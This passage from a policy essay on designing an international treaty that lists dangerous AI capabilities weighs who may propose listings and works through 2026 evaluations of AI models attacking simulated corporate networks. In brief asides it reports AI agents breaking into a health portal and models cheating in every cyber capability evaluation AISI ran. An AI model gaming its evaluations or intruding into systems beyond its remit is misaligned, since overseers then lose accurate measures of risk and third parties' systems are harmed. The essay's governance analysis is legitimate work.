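OpenAI's position has become more ambitious over 2026. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described state and federal rules as groundwork for a "US-led global framework". In September, Lehane wanted governments to agree on common measurements and on safety bars for when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman wrote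 that "society" would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, which leaves open who would make the first proposal.

In September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common standards, with government help where the law made this difficult, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave legislation a larger role. La Nación reports that regulators would be able to block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

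Either plan would give American companies a strong influence over the first draft. A threshold would start in their proposals, pass into American law and only then reach other countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems should lie with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. It also argues that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be at the centre of standard-setting. The Medicare case supports the second point, since Australia suffered the breach and had no part in the tests that led to it.

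Both companies' proposals would also set conditions for continuing development, and neither includes a permanent ban. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". By contrast, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If developers controlled the agenda, the treaty's parties might never consider such a ban. Governments may have good reasons to reject one, but someone should be able to propose it.

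### Four ways for developers to take part

Of the four designs, only a duty to notify can make a developer disclose information it would rather keep private. The duty should cover unexpected behavior as well as the results of planned tests, so that a developer must report an agent breaking into a health portal even if nobody was testing for it. The likely abuse is evasion. A company may avoid looking for reportable capabilities, describe a capability as a bug, or bury a serious result among hundreds of trivial ones. The treaty body would need staff who could understand the reports and the power to ask companies questions.

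A right to comment would let developers raise the points they want to raise, such as that a proposed test measures the wrong thing or that a safeguard doesn't work on some models. Developers might use comments to cause delay or present selective evidence, but other companies could respond, and a comment alone wouldn't start the process of adding an item to the list. The main weakness is that developers could comment only after someone else had made a proposal.

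A developer could petition by writing a complete proposal and looking for a party willing to submit it, much as industry groups do at the International Maritime Organization. This would bring out early evidence from companies that want a common rule. But a company could look for a state that hosts its data centres and won't read the proposal closely. The treaty could make this harder by requiring the sponsor to publish the company's original draft, disclose any financial ties to the company and explain its own reasons for supporting the listing.

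A full right to propose would add certainty, because the review committee would have to consider the file even if every government preferred not to discuss it. It would help most with a developer that wanted to expose a capability against its home government's wishes. It also invites the most abuse. A company could disrupt a rival's launch or stock market listing with a well-timed proposal, even one that failed. The treaty would also have to define "developer", and a definition broad enough to keep a few large firms from controlling the agenda would let a company file through subsidiaries.

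The designs also differ in how they treat people and companies with less power than the largest laboratories.

| Design | Small developers | Open-weight developers | Employees who disagree with their company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | A size threshold spares them, but may miss a small firm with a dangerous model | Must report before publishing the weights, since they can't recall them | Can reveal a missing or false report if the law protects them |
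| Right to comment | Have the same right but fewer staff to use it | Can warn that an entry would amount to a ban on publication | Need a right of their own, with a confidential channel |
| Petition with a sponsoring state | Can succeed with one willing government, but have fewer contacts | Can approach states that rely on open models | Can seek a sponsor themselves if the treaty accepts petitions from individuals |
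| Full right to propose | Lose it under a size threshold, or face more proposals from richer rivals | May have to fight entries that closed rivals wrote | Have no voice, because management decides what to file |

Small developers are the hardest group to assign obligations to. Lehane wants obligations to follow capabilities, but he also wants them to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. OpenAI has held a view like this since at least 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* warned against applying similar standards to technology far below the most powerful systems. Lehane's two aims will conflict if a small company builds a listed capability cheaply. A treaty could exempt small developers from routine reports but still require them to report any result that matches the description of a listed capability.

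Employees need separate treatment because a company's formal position may hide a dispute. More than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back international work on ways to steer the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their executives were saying similar things, so the statement doesn't show much disagreement. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is clearer evidence of a dispute. The researcher accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", NDTV reported. SB 53 protects employees who raise safety concerns, though its penalties are relatively weak according to Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, cited in Fortune (2025). Under a treaty, an engineer in one country might report to an international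 body in another, and each party would have to protect that disclosure in its own law.

A duty to notify seems the most valuable of the four, because no optional right would fix a delay like the 29 days before OpenAI told Australia. Comments and sponsored petitions would add only what companies are willing to volunteer. A full right to propose would add less than it first appears to, because a large developer that wants a listing can already draft one and take it to governments, and under a rule like Stockholm's it would need to convince only one. Before sponsoring a company's petition, a government could ask the company to share its test data and to follow the proposed restriction from the day the petition is filed.

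## One AI capability under five rules of initiative

Applying these rules to the same case makes their differences clearer. Suppose a treaty with a capability list had been in force since January 2026, with Britain, the United States and China among its parties, and someone wanted to add this entry: "AI systems able, without human help, to carry out a multi-step attack on an organisation's computer network." The treaty is invented, but the evidence about the capability is real and mostly public, so we can date when each kind of proposer could have acted.

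### The evidence from April to December 2026

Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, often before their release. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to control fully, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The simulated company had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

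AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the April version had failed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general release.

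By the summer the capability had spread further. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for publication by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July and updated on 12 August, reports that the model finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had finished it by then.

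OpenAI's own evidence concerns stronger targets. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its published examples, a browser and an operating system, fit the second condition better than they fit an entry about whole networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

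The newest result is from 1 December. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11.

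There is good reason to be cautious about these results, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was responding to the intrusion. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

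The wording of the entry therefore determines when there was enough evidence to list the capability. If weakly defended networks count, the date is April. If the entry requires a hardened network, the date is September if OpenAI's claim is accepted, or December if AISI's is required, and a cautious committee might still want a test with human defenders. The annex would also need rules on how a model may pass, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

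### Who could have filed

The table gives the earliest filing date that the evidence would support for the broad version of the entry, which covers weakly defended networks.

| Rule | Earliest filing in 2026 | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party | April | AISI's first Mythos results |
| Two parties from different regions | April if filing is enough; no date yet if both must first restrict the capability at home | AISI's results, then joint British and American tests from July |
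| A party or an expert body | April for a party, mid-May for a cautious panel | By May, results for models from two companies |
| Scientific alert requiring an answer | Mid-May, with an answer by the end of the month | The same |
| Developer's petition with a sponsoring state | April for Anthropic, 7 August for OpenAI | The developers' own tests |

Under a one-party rule, Britain was the obvious candidate, because its institute, AISI, had run the tests. It might still have hesitated, because AISI relies on developers for early access to their models. Other parties could have cited the British results. The American government's knowledge was uneven. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI was testing Mythos in April, while CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, had been briefed but had no access to the model.

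Under a rule requiring two regions, Britain and the United States could have put together a joint file, since they are in different regions and already test models together. The first evidence they published together on this range was about a Chinese model, and two allies will probably agree more readily about a rival's product than about their own. But if the treaty had copied Rotterdam and required both governments to restrict the capability first, they would have had nothing to file, since neither is known to have banned such systems. The notifying country's own exposure also matters under Rotterdam. The closest British statement on this came only in December, when Haigh said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

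An expert body's power to propose additions would have mattered only if no party had proposed one. In April, a panel might reasonably have waited because the evidence was limited to one model from one company. That reason no longer applied by 14 May, when Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered the new results. Real panels would have been slower, because the EU's had no members until June and the UN's published its first brief in September.

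If the panel could only issue an alert and the council had two weeks to reply, as in the EU, an alert on 14 May would have required an answer by 28 May. The council could reasonably have refused, because AISI had said that its ranges lacked defenders. By December that reason would have looked much weaker. A duty to answer is more useful if the experts can present new evidence and make the council justify its refusal again.

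OpenAI could have been the first to petition for the hardened version of the entry. It reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, 117 days before AISI published the Zero Energy result. But it released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so a petition in August would have asked governments to restrict a product four weeks before its launch. An entry worded like OpenAI's framework would also have covered Astra but not Mythos Preview, at least on the evidence then public, so Anthropic would have had more commercial reason than OpenAI to petition for it.

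### The chance that a review starts

By May, most of these rules would have allowed a proposal based on published evidence. They differ in how many people had to be willing to make one, and a simple model helps show how much that matters.

For each holder of the right of initiative, let k be the chance that it knows of the danger, w the chance that it is willing to act and m the chance that it has the means to prepare a proposal. If these are independent, the holder files with probability k × w × m. With n holders acting independently, the chance that at least one of them starts a review is:

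P = 1 − (1 − k₁w₁m₁) × (1 − k₂w₂m₂) × … × (1 − kₙwₙmₙ)

All the inputs that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose three states are well informed (k = 0.8) and capable (m = 1) but reluctant (w = 0.2). Each files with probability 0.16, so the chance that all three stay silent is 0.84³, or 59%, and a review starts 41% of the time. An expert body that knows less (k = 0.6) but is keener (w = 0.8) and equally capable (m = 1) files with probability 0.48. Adding it raises the chance of a review to 69%.

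The assumption that the states decide independently is doubtful, because all three governments have AI companies to protect and may be willing or unwilling together. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that all three are willing and an 80% chance that none is. Adding the expert body then raises the chance of a review from 20% to 58%. Its contribution grows from 28 percentage points to 38 because it is the only holder whose willingness doesn't depend on the same politics.

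The table extends the calculation to all five rules, with some further assumptions. The three states are in different regions, and under the two-party rule at least two of them must file. The experts issue an alert with probability 0.48, and the developer files a petition with probability 0.2. An alert or a petition informs every state and raises its willingness from 0.2 to 0.3. The states can still act without either.

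| Rule | States decide independently | States' willingness fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party | 41% | 20% |
| Two parties from different regions | 7% | 18% |
| A party or an expert body | 69% | 58% |
| Alert that a state must take up | 53% | 25% |
| Developer's petition with a sponsoring state | 46% | 22% |

When governments' decisions are correlated, every rule does worse except the one that requires two parties, which does better. That rule suits a danger that alarms all governments at once, but works very poorly for one that worries only a single government. An alert is a fair substitute for a full right to propose when governments decide independently. It adds only five points when their decisions are correlated, because one of the same reluctant governments must still act on it.

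Adding parties also helps less if their willingness to start a review is correlated. Ten states with the same inputs would start one 83% of the time if they acted independently, but only 20% of the time if their willingness was fully correlated.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that k was high for this capability, because AISI published its results. Raising k from 0.8 to 1 for three independent states lifts the chance of a review only from 41% to 49%. Doubling their willingness to 0.4 instead lifts it to 69%, as much as adding the expert body does. There are some signs of willingness. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the moment a "tipping point" and hoped for a global agreement on AI. But it is much easier for a government to hope for an agreement than to propose restricting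 a particular capability.

### Six reviews a year

The calculation so far counts every extra proposer as a gain, which overstates the benefit because someone has to read the proposals. Suppose, again for illustration, that the review committee can handle six proposals a year. A proposal counts as sound if a full review would support it.

Under a narrow rule, the committee receives four proposals, three of them sound, and reviews them all. Under an open rule, it receives fifteen, six of them sound. If it picks six of the fifteen at random, it reviews 6 × 6/15, or 2.4, sound proposals on average. The open rule doubles the number of sound proposals submitted but reduces the average number reviewed from 3 to 2.4.

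A filter can reverse this. If someone removes six of the nine unsound proposals before the committee chooses, nine proposals remain, and the committee reviews an average of 6 × 6/9, or 4, sound ones. Removing only three would match the narrow rule. Even if the filter removed one sound proposal along with six unsound ones, the committee would still review 3.75 sound ones on average.

Proposals that aren't reviewed remain pending. If fifteen new ones arrive every year, the backlog grows by nine a year without a filter and by three with one. Either way, a committee that chose at random would soon leave urgent proposals waiting along with trivial ones, so it would need a way to rank them. If it could pick out the six sound proposals at a glance, it could review them all without a filter, but then it would hardly need a full review.

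A completeness check is a poor filter, because an unsound proposal can have every section filled in. Rotterdam's committee accepted seven of 35 complete notifications in 2025. To remove unsound proposals, someone has to judge their merits quickly and on limited evidence. For a capability listing, that might mean checking whether anyone outside the company has reproduced the test result. That check would have stopped few proposals about The Last Ones, but it would have stopped an OpenAI petition on 7 August, when the company's evidence was still preliminary and internal.

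### Agenda-setters and gatekeepers

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up. If only three AI powers can propose listings, they can do this without casting a vote. In the model, this happens in 80% of cases, when none of the correlated states proposes a listing.

Whoever runs the filter has a related power, which the literature calls gatekeeping. A gatekeeper can't get anything listed but can stop a proposal from reaching the people who can. In legislatures, committees often hold this power, and some legislatures let a majority of members pull a bill out of a committee that hasn't acted on it. Stockholm's resubmission and appeal rules serve a similar purpose. A filter for AI proposals would need similar rules, particularly if the secretariat running it depended on money from the states whose companies stood to lose.

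The model also leaves out the content of proposals. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that a proposer gains a lot when voters can only accept or reject its text. Voters who dislike the status quo enough will accept a proposal quite different from the one they would have written. A conference alarmed by the December results might accept an entry built around one company's monitoring system if the alternative was no entry. The proposer has much less influence if the conference can amend the text, or if there is also a rival proposal, as there was from Russia in 2019.

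The formula also does not account for proposers reacting to each other. A government that knows the expert body can file a proposal may leave that unpleasant job to it. If adding the experts cut each independent state's willingness from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a review would be 60% instead of 69%, still well above the 41% without them. Holders may also know less than they think, or hold back a proposal to trade it for something else. A review is only the first step, and the formula does not account for the voting that follows under the Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions.

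The formula's most serious omission is time. John Kingdon, who studied American policymaking in the 1980s, found that issues advance when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, usually for a short period. These correspond roughly to the formula's knowledge, means and willingness. The formula multiplies them as fixed values, but a government's willingness to act on AI hacking was probably higher just after the Hugging Face attack than a month before it. A 41% chance also means something different over a week, a year or a decade.

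### What 226 days would mean for this capability

Governments took 226 days after the Salisbury attack to propose listing novichoks. Unlike novichoks, which did not become more dangerous during that time, AI systems keep improving while governments decide.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, and a model must succeed 80% of the time within a fixed computing budget. At that rate, task length would roughly triple in 226 days (about 7.4 months, or nearly 1.6 doublings). If models could complete one-hour tasks on the day of an incident, newer models could complete three-hour tasks by the time anyone filed.

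The estimate is fairly stable when any single model is left out, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would mean growth of 2.8 to 3.5 times. It does depend on the period measured. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would mean slightly less than a doubling. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the 4.7-month trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results marked a new trend or a single jump, partly because the two models had nearly exhausted its longest tasks. Threefold growth is therefore probably a low estimate for 2026, though the trend describes a set of test tasks and is not a forecast.

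The dates in the AI case support the same point without a fitted curve. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. A proposal 226 days later would have arrived on 19 November, less than two weeks before AISI announced that two models had solved a hardened network that was meant to remain unsolved into 2027.

By then the listing would also have been harder to enforce. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after the Mythos announcement and could finish the same range, though less reliably. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Help Net Security reported that Haigh put the lag at four to six months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The novichok interval, 7.4 months, is longer than both of these lags. If a treaty relied on developers to control access to listed systems, anyone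 could be able to download such a system before a government had proposed listing it.

A faster right of initiative would remove only part of the delay. The novichok listing took another 600 days after the joint proposal to enter into force. If the 4.7-month doubling trend continued over that period, growth would be about 18-fold, though AISI's data can't support extrapolating nearly that far. Even if growth were a fraction of that, the committee would be reviewing evidence about models that developers had replaced long before.
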